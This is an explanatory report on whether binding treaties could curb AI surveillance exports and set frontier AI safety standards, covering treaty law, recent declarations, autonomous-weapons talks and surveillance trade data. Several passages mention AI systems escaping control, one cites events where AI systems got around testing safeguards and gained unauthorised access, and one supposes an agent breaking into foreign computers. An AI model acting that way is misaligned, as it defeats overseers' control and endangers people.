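# Binding treaties on AI surveillance exports and frontier AI safety standards: precedents and feasibility

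## What would the two treaties do, and what makes an agreement binding?

A treaty on AI surveillance exports would curb the sale of AI-based monitoring systems to governments likely to abuse them. A treaty on frontier AI safety would oblige states to hold the developers of the most capable AI models to minimum safety standards. As of 5 December 2026, neither treaty exists. Governments have issued declarations and voluntary codes on both subjects, but states can ignore these without breaking any law, whereas a treaty creates a legal duty between states.

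### Restricting surveillance exports

AI surveillance technology means systems that use AI to identify, track or profile people, such as facial recognition and tools that analyse intercepted data. Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, also includes social media monitoring and "smart policing". In a 2019 survey, Feldstein found at least 75 of 176 countries using such technology, but did not separate lawful uses from unlawful ones. They are hard to separate because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or repressive uses. For example, the same camera network can be used to find a lost child or to identify everyone who attended a demonstration.

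The surveillance export treaty would require exporting states to make their companies apply for a licence before selling certain systems abroad, and to refuse the licence where the buyer would probably use the system for repression. The people who benefit would live in other countries. In March 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct with much the same purpose. The text, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), lists dissidents, journalists and human rights defenders among those at risk.

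### Setting standards for frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next.

A treaty on frontier AI safety standards would govern what companies and agencies in its member states build. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that oversight begin once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. Auditors would then examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, instead asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no state would permit.

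National law could do some of this, but Scholefield and colleagues report several reasons why researchers also want an international agreement. The supply chain for AI hardware crosses many countries, so checking compliance takes cooperation. Competition between states could lead each to neglect safety. Harm may also spread beyond the country where the model was built. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, made this last argument at the United Nations on 26 September 2026, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026). The dangers Balakrishnan listed included autonomous systems that escape control and rogue actors who use AI to make biological weapons. Either could kill people in countries that had no part in developing the system. But experts disagree about how likely such events are, and a government that thinks they are unlikely has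 less reason to accept limits.

### Who pays and who gains

When a government refuses to let one of its firms sell a camera system to a foreign police force, the firm loses the contract. The residents of the foreign city benefit, but they do not vote in the exporting country and have little to offer in return. The states behind the 2023 code gave reasons consistent with this situation. In the DFAT text, they call the misuse of surveillance tools contrary to their shared values and a source of moral concern to their citizens. Self-interest plays some part, because an exporter that holds back wants its rivals to do the same. Otherwise the police force buys its cameras elsewhere, and the exporter loses a sale without protecting anyone. But a rival's sale does not normally endanger the exporter's own population.

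A treaty on frontier AI safety might give governments a stronger motive to negotiate, because each would accept limits at home in exchange for limits on everyone else, and its own citizens would be among those protected. It would also give them a motive to cheat, since a state that trusts its own developers may most prefer that the others comply while it does not.

The distinction also matters legally. Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers serious breaches. When one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others may normally suspend or end the treaty only by unanimous agreement, although a party that the breach specially affects may suspend it towards the offender. But in treaties where one party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party", any other party may suspend its own obligations. Disarmament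 treaties are the usual example. A frontier AI treaty would plausibly qualify too, because if one state secretly trained a forbidden model, every other state would have to reconsider its own restraint.

Article 60 also withholds these remedies for provisions that protect "the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character. A surveillance export treaty might fall under that rule, although lawyers could dispute whether a trade restriction counts as humanitarian. If it does, one exporter's illegal sale would not free the others to sell. That seems right, since such retaliation would hurt the people the treaty is meant to protect. But the parties would lose the simplest response to a breach and would need to find another penalty.

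### From signature to domestic law

The Vienna Convention has been in force since January 1980. By February 2026, 118 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A "convention", a "protocol" and an exchange of letters can therefore all be treaties, and a document with a formal-sounding title may create no legal duty. Companies cannot be parties to a treaty in this sense. Neither can the European Union, because it is not a state, but it could still take part because the Convention preserves the legal force of agreements between states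 and other subjects of international law.

Negotiators first adopt a text, by a two-thirds vote if they meet at an international conference and have not chosen another rule. States then sign it. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty so provides, but major treaties usually require ratification as well. In that case, a signature expresses willingness to continue the process but not yet consent to be bound, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Signing does immediately oblige a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a frontier treaty and then rushed to finish a prohibited model before ratifying might well violate this duty.

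Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. Domestic approval must often come first; in the United States, two thirds of the senators present must vote in favour. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

Even a ratified treaty may not yet be in force. The text normally sets a condition, such as a number of ratifications, and if it sets none, every negotiating state must consent. A low number would let an AI treaty take effect early, but perhaps among states that neither export surveillance systems nor train frontier models. Negotiators could require ratification by particular countries instead, but any one of those countries could then keep the treaty from taking effect. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents.

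A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or changes the effect of a provision for itself. A treaty may prohibit reservations, and the Convention rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations work reciprocally, so if one state exempts its military models from a frontier treaty, the parties that accept the reservation gain the same exemption in their dealings with it. This gives states a real reason not to make such a reservation. Reciprocity is a much weaker deterrent when an exporter exempts surveillance sales to a favoured customer, because the people who lose protection belong to neither the exporting state nor the parties that accept its reservation. Where a few states negotiate a treaty and each consents only on condition that all apply the whole text, a reservation needs every party's acceptance. That rule would suit a frontier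 treaty among the main AI powers.

States can also leave, and most treaties contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, a party may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give at least twelve months' notice. That is a long time for frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise technical thresholds as often as every couple of months. A state could argue that technical progress had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it consented. This argument would probably fail, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and they would be negotiating about rapid progress in AI.

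AI progresses quickly, so a treaty's technical terms may need updating. But under the Convention's default rule, an amendment does not bind an existing party that rejects it. If negotiators wrote a list of surveillance products or a definition of "frontier" into the main text, parties could end up bound by different versions. A treaty can avoid this by putting technical details in an annex and setting an easier procedure for changing it.

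The last step is domestic implementation. A treaty in force binds states, which must perform it in good faith and may not use their own law to excuse a failure. But companies do most of the camera selling and model training, and the treaty applies to them only through national rules. A party to the surveillance treaty would need a licensing statute, officials who can assess foreign buyers, and penalties for firms that evade the rules. A party to the frontier treaty would need the legal power to inspect developers and stop them.

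### Treaties, export control regimes and political commitments

The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. States that join it take on duties under international law.

An export control regime, by contrast, is a group of supplier states that agree on lists of goods needing an export licence. Each state applies the lists through its own law, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for conventional arms and dual-use goods. An exporter that ships a listed product without a licence can be prosecuted under national law. A member government that fails to put an agreed item on its national list breaks a promise to the group but does not violate a treaty.

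A political commitment is a declaration, code or arrangement that states promise to follow without creating a legal duty. A recent example is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. The president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers of 20 countries signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 the next day. No American or Chinese leader was on the original list. The signatories call for mandatory testing of models before release and ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. They do not define "frontier". Garekar reported that the document calls for binding government oversight, which overstates it, because the signatories bound themselves to nothing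 and proposed only to explore a new institution.

A binding treaty may still demand little of states. Balakrishnan suggested that states consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. This kind of treaty often starts by setting out principles and institutions, leaving detailed obligations to later protocols. States may ratify the framework and never agree on the protocols. Some researchers, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, expect non-binding agreements to account for most progress in the short term and perhaps help prepare for treaties. Governments can conclude such agreements quickly and revise them without a new round of ratification, but they can also abandon them quickly.

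### Four tests of feasibility

Each treaty's feasibility depends on whether negotiators can define the rule, whether anyone can check compliance, whether the states that matter will join, and whether violators will face consequences.

A definition has to tell officials and companies which transactions or models the rule covers. Dual use makes this difficult for surveillance exports, since the same product may be harmless with one buyer and dangerous with another. It is difficult for frontier models because the set of models that count as frontier keeps changing.

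The two treaties would need different evidence of compliance. An export treaty needs evidence of what a company sold and how the buyer used it, and the buyer may be a police force with strong reasons to hide that use. A frontier treaty needs evidence about work inside laboratories and data centres. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article on designing AI agents to obey treaties, points out that this kind of monitoring risks exposing sensitive information, a problem that has undercut past arms control agreements.

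The third test depends on which countries join more than on how many. A surveillance treaty needs the countries whose companies supply the market or could replace the current suppliers. A frontier treaty needs the countries where developers train the most capable models, above all the United States and China. Ratification by a hundred other countries would not make up for the absence of those two, although it might put pressure on them to join.

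Most treaties have no court with automatic power to hear a complaint and no police to enforce a judgment, so other states have to penalize a breach. *Treaty-Following AI* lists possible consequences, including damage to reputation, non-compliance in return, the breaking of diplomatic relations, and countermeasures such as economic sanctions that would otherwise be unlawful. These might deter a small exporter but not a state with a commanding lead in AI. The article notes that weaker states could therefore doubt such a state's promises, including any promise to share the benefits of the technology.

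Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. Strict inspections make cheating harder, but they may discourage a government with secrets to protect from joining. A treaty with vague definitions is easier to sign, but then nobody can prove that a party has violated it.

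## What have states agreed about AI so far?

The most binding agreement states have reached on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, a treaty on human rights rather than the safety of frontier models. The other agreements are political commitments. Governments have published the full text of some, but one understanding between the United States and China became public through an American official's television interview.

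### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It began negotiating the convention in spring 2022 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. States outside Europe can join, and Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States have signed. The European Commission and the United States dominated the talks and China was absent, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study of the negotiations by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

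The convention requires its parties to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must implement principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest the decision. Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, and to consider banning or suspending uses that are incompatible with human rights.

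These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's rules or address the risks those companies create through "other appropriate measures". A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

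GPPi expects the exemptions for companies and national security to weaken the convention. For frontier models, the research exemption may matter just as much, because private companies train these models and some of the feared harms, such as a system escaping control, could occur before release. A state could probably comply with the convention without examining a frontier model. The convention also has little bearing on surveillance exports. It could restrict how a party's own police use facial recognition, but it has no rule on export licences, and a repressive government that buys such a system is unlikely to have joined.

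The convention sets no technical standard because its negotiators wrote one set of principles for every kind of AI system, from software that sorts benefit claims to chatbots, and organised them around effects on people's rights. It has no threshold for training compute, no list of dangerous capabilities and no test that a model must pass before release. Each party decides what adequate risk management means. GPPi finds that the negotiators' compromises made the treaty more accessible to states around the world and easier to adapt to new technology. A numerical threshold would also have gone out of date quickly.

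The convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Five is a small number, but states have been slow to ratify. There were 19 signatories when Armenia signed on 27 January 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice republished by the Center for Eurasian Studies (2026). Albania signed on 15 June. The European Union ratified on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), but it is not a Council of Europe member state, so its ratification cannot count towards the required three.

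As of mid-June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed no ratification by the ten other signatories alphabetically between Albania and Liechtenstein, and no date on which the convention would take effect for the EU. If the database was up to date, the convention still lacked the five ratifications it needed and could not enter into force before October 2026.

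### Summits and United Nations bodies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has recorded more than 1,300 national and international AI policies. GPPi notes that the vast majority are non-binding.

The best-known international agreements on AI came out of a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would manage severe risks. The summits then turned towards investment and adoption, and in Paris in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. Meanwhile, the G7 group of large democracies drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers through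 its Hiroshima process.

The United Nations has created institutions to study and discuss AI rather than setting rules for it. In August 2025 the General Assembly established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. At the Dialogue, governments and other participants discuss AI governance. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and another for New York in 2027. Neither body deals with military AI or can impose obligations on states.

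They could still make a treaty more likely. Governments that disagree about how dangerous frontier models are will find it hard to agree on limits, and a panel with members from every region may persuade some that would distrust an American or British assessment. One precedent is climate policy, where governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988 and adopted a framework convention four years later. But that convention set no binding emission targets, so a shared view of the science does not guarantee strict rules.

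### The Call for Control

The call that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 is closer to what a frontier AI treaty would contain. Its signatories justify it partly by citing recent events in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They make three requests, each to a different group.

They want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, in addition to mandatory testing before release. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. The institution they want UN member states to explore would also "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

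The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since only a government can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to legislate. The capability threshold is the more original idea, because it would require states to meet based on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. This would require agreed tests, which the call leaves to the proposed institution.

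The official list, which Finland's president published on 21 September 2026, had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc's count of 21 countries may include Finland twice or a country that signed later, as the call remained open for endorsement. The countries on the list extend well beyond Europe and include Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan had not signed by that date. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

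### The Paris declaration

Britain, France and Japan did sign the next document, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). It resulted from a meeting of leaders, company executives and researchers that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026, and the French presidency published it that evening. Press counts of signatories differ here too. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies.

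The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, the tenth company in the press report, is not on the Dutch list. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

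The declaration is more detailed than the September call. Its signatories commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and governments commit to confidential channels for employees to report dangers without fear of retaliation.

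Developers also promise a way to shut models down, during training and internal use as well as after public release. This goes further than the Council of Europe convention, which largely does not cover unreleased systems. But the promise covers only operations the developer controls. Several signatories publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. On this problem, the developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove the safeguards, and stress the benefits of open publication for research.

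Qualifications elsewhere weaken the commitments considerably. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that already limits outside access could continue much as before. On serious incidents, the signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The firmest sentence commits them to strict compliance with rigorous safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise, so it would require nothing of a company in a country without such standards.

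The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both criticisms are fair. The text has no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check whether signatories keep their promises. Its main value for a future treaty may be that negotiators could adopt its common evaluation methods and incident classification, if the signatories agree on them.

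### Understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China signed neither text, but they made their own arrangements in 2026. President Donald Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington for three days in late September. The White House then released a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is due to meet next by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about systems far beyond human ability. The White House said that China had agreed to use the term.

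China's foreign ministry issued its own one-page statement, which was light on details, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments agreed on the main points, which were a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue scheduled for November. The Chinese side also said the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

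Each government published its own summary of the September understanding, but neither summary is an agreed text. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into computers in China, nothing in the summaries would oblige the United States to report it. The channel might still be useful, since a government that suspects an attack could at least ask whether it was an accident.

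Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, relies on that interview and cites no document.

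Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. He said in one answer that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The broader version would bar a drone from choosing its own target, while the narrower one would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Without a text, nobody outside the two governments can tell which version the presidents accepted, or whether Xi would describe it in the same way. Xi had reached a similar but narrower understanding with President Joe Biden in November 2024, when both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House put the point in writing.

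None of this is a treaty or sets a safety standard for frontier models, but it shows that the two governments are willing to discuss AI risks with each other while they compete over the technology. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Autonomous weapons as a test

For more than ten years, states have debated whether to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and attack targets without human intervention. The debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its members regulate particular weapons by adding protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. In 1995 they added a protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which no army had yet used.

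Over three years, a group of government experts worked out "elements" of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts agreed that autonomous weapons should operate under responsible human command, that commanders should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The same month, more than 70 states declared that they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

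The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. The most detailed account of the outcome is in Japanese: 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). It compares the main proposals with the decision:

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
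| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision | A document whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Under the decision, the experts will draft a document in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Their previous mandate was only to assemble elements. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chared the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". The decision does not contain the word "negotiate", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to do so. It had also pointed out that the elements mostly restate general principles of the law of war and contain no ban on weapons whose behaviour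 nobody can predict, although many states supported one.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia prevented a stronger result. Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, arguing in a working paper that governments can revise a non-binding document as the technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. Both reasons would apply equally to frontier models. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians.

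The parties decide by consensus, so a few objections outweighed a large majority. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Opinion was clearer in a 29 October vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 states backed a call for the parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained. The General Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority but cannot oblige anyone to negotiate.

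How far this applies to frontier AI safety is uncertain. Armed forces expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars, and governments rarely give up such weapons while their rivals keep them. Governments may be more willing to accept limits on a model that could escape its developer's control, because that would endanger them too. But frontier models also have military uses and great commercial value, so resistance could be even stronger. The Geneva talks show that broad support among states does not produce binding rules when major military powers object and the forum requires consensus. The same difficulty will return in 2028, because the experts must also adopt their report by consensus, including its recommendation on whether the document should be binding.

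## Who sells AI surveillance technology, and who buys it?

A surveillance export treaty would have to deal with several products that come from different kinds of companies and depend on AI to very different degrees.

### The products

Facial recognition software, which depends entirely on AI, measures a face in an image and looks for a match in a database. Governments often buy it as part of a "safe city" package. According to the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre, these packages often include thousands of cameras that can recognise faces and number plates. Chinese versions often add a control room from which police can follow people through public spaces in real time. Most of this equipment would work without AI, but officers would have to watch the footage themselves, whereas AI lets them search a whole city's cameras for one person.

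Interception tools collect private communications. Some copy data as it crosses the internet, while others imitate a mobile phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. Police and intelligence agencies store and analyse this data in monitoring centres. Collecting it does not require AI, but an agency with millions of messages can use AI to transcribe, translate and sort them. Social media monitoring is similar, except that many of the posts are public.

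Spyware exploits software flaws to secretly enter a phone or computer and extract its data. It does not need AI, although a buyer may use AI to analyse the data. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that spyware has featured in some of the best-documented cases of serious abuse, including unlawful detention and torture. A treaty that covered only systems using AI would miss one of the most dangerous products on the market. Negotiators could avoid this if the treaty defined the goods it covers by what they do to people, whatever technology they use.

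### The exporters

Customs statistics have no category for surveillance AI, so Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) built their own record of the trade from 2008 to 2021 in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They started with the 1,300 references behind Feldstein's 2019 survey and confirmed that 313 of them described an actual deal. They then searched company websites and news reports, using software to extract the details and research assistants to check them, and repeated the search for the surveillance AI firms listed in a commercial database of companies.

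Researchers found 1,636 deals between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Together they accounted for only 28 per cent of the total. China also exported the most city-wide systems, with 158 deals, followed by Germany with 124.

These numbers are a rough guide to the market. The researchers relied largely on company announcements, so secret sales are missing. They knew the value of only about 5 per cent of the deals. Among those, the typical Chinese contract ($22.5 million) was about as large as the typical contract from elsewhere ($21.5 million). They also defined surveillance AI broadly. Their examples include a German company's security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and Israeli technology that helped Brazilian police seize a drug smuggler's assets.

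Beraja and colleagues tested whether China's lead simply reflects its success in exporting advanced goods by comparing the surveillance deals with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one sold the other anything in each category, adjusting for distance and the size of the two economies. China was about as likely as other exporters to trade with a given country in the other technologies, but its relative advantage in surveillance AI was 47 percentage points larger. The United States had the next largest advantage, more than ten points behind.

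Demand inside China is probably part of the explanation. Chinese police forces buy a lot of surveillance AI and give their suppliers access to valuable training data, such as street camera footage. In earlier work, the same researchers found that companies that won these police contracts became more likely to export. An export treaty would not affect this source of China's advantage, because it would not restrict domestic sales.

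### The buyers

Democracies buy more surveillance AI than autocracies do. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the 100 largest economies, using Beraja and colleagues' figures:

| Importing countries | From China | From the United States | From all other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

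Mature democracies are richer on average, so they buy more of most advanced goods. Once the researchers allowed for this, autocracies and weak democracies were slightly more likely, by about 3 percentage points, to import surveillance AI than their other purchases would suggest.

The pattern in China's own exports is much stronger. Compared with its sales of other frontier technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such difference. Google, IBM and Microsoft have restricted some of these sales, but their policies don't explain the gap between the two countries, because the first dates from 2018 and the results for earlier deals were similar.

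Still, nearly two thirds of the average autocracy's deals were with suppliers from neither China nor the United States. Even if both countries joined a treaty and enforced it perfectly, autocracies could buy from many other companies.

Research from March 2026 suggests that China is more dominant in Africa. IDS studied 11 African countries whose governments had together spent at least $2 billion on AI-enabled surveillance of public spaces, according to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026). Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reported that Nigeria alone had spent more than $470 million. Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries, and Chinese banks were increasingly lending governments the money, according to Nyabiage in the South China Morning Post.

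Cheap credit could make a Chinese supplier hard to replace, since a rival would have to offer both the cameras and the loan. But Beraja and colleagues found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Finance may help China win particular contracts without explaining the worldwide pattern of its surveillance AI exports.

### Do exports cause repression?

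Beraja and colleagues provide good evidence about who buys surveillance AI and some evidence about when. In autocracies and weak democracies, a large increase in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI in the same year. Imports had not been rising beforehand and did not stay high afterwards. The estimates are imprecise, but the researchers found no such pattern in mature democracies, in imports from the United States or in other frontier technologies. Imports of Chinese weapons did follow a similar pattern.

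The researchers conclude that unrest probably leads these governments to buy. This is plausible, but it concerns the cause of the imports rather than their effect. The result is also harder to interpret because their measure of unrest, which comes from a database of news reports, counts arrests of activists as well as protests. In a year of high "unrest", the government may therefore have already begun a crackdown and bought cameras as part of it.

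The evidence about what followed these imports is weaker. Autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest saw a larger decline in the quality of their elections between the mid-2000s and about 2020. However, imports from the United States in the same circumstances were associated with a similar decline, though this finding is less certain. Beraja and colleagues say that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards greater control.

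Only 1 of the 21 countries with above-average imports during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 with below-average imports. The difference is large, but it depends on a handful of countries.

None of these comparisons can show what a government would have done without the import. It might have bought a similar system elsewhere, hired more informers or sent soldiers against the protesters. It might also have failed to identify the organisers, in which case the sale made a difference. The effect of a sale probably varies with the product and the buyer. A police force that already has a list of dissidents gains less from facial recognition than one that does not know who attended a protest.

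A surveillance export treaty could be justified without proof that exports worsen repression on average. A licensing officer assesses one product and one buyer, and could reasonably refuse a sale to a police force that already jails peaceful protesters. The average effect matters more when exporting governments decide whether the treaty is worth its cost to their companies. If buying governments make their purchases when they face unrest, even a licensing process that only delayed sales might keep a system out of use while a protest movement was most vulnerable.

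### Replacement suppliers

Supply controls work best when a few companies make a product and their governments cooperate. Of the surveillance technologies, spyware comes closest to having only a few makers. Bromley and Maletta searched public sources for companies that make spyware, interception tools and related equipment, and found 188 in 31 countries. Of these, 43 make spyware, and 25 of the 43 are in Israel (11), Italy (9) and India (5). Bromley and Maletta also report that most governments depend entirely on private companies for such tools because they cannot make their own. AI models that find and exploit software flaws could soon reduce this dependence by making the tools easier to build.

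The SIPRI count gives a small firm the same weight as a large military contractor, and it probably misses companies in China and Russia, where public information is harder to find. It also excludes facial recognition and social media analysis, because most governments have been unwilling to put these under export control. No comparable list exists for the products that depend most on AI, but the 36 exporting countries in Beraja and colleagues' data suggest that buyers have plenty of choice.

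By SIPRI's count, 41 of the 188 companies, including 18 of the 43 spyware makers, are in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement: China, Cyprus, Israel, North Macedonia, Serbia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because SIPRI lists all of these countries except China as applying Wassenaar's dual-use list through their own laws. China also enforces most of the list's restrictions, according to Wagner and Horth (2025), in *Digital technologies, human rights and global trade*.

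Governments that use the same list can still make different decisions. One can require a licence for spyware and then grant it to almost anyone. The larger gaps are therefore in how strictly governments judge buyers and in what the list leaves out, above all facial recognition, and getting more countries to adopt the existing list would not close either gap.

Intermediaries create another problem. *Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, describes two main kinds. Brokers buy software flaws, or the code that exploits them, from researchers and sell them on, sometimes through other brokers. Resellers take a finished product, often rename it or add training and technical support, and find new customers. From as early as 2012, for example, the Italian company RCS Lab helped sell products made by Hacking Team, another Italian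 company, to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan.

Many resellers operate from countries with weak rules, which makes it easier to move products across borders. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, reports that intermediaries have enabled some sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented. Roberts and colleagues relied heavily on anonymous interviews, so they cannot say how common such sales are. But a treaty that applied only to manufacturers would clearly be easy to evade, so a treaty would also need to cover brokering and re-export from the first buyer's country.

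Investors might be easier to regulate than the spyware companies themselves. The Atlantic Council identified 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11 a year earlier, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. Israel had 26 and Italy 12. The United States could restrict this investment without the agreement of any country where spyware companies operate. Companies with other funding would survive but might find it harder to grow.

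### Building systems at home

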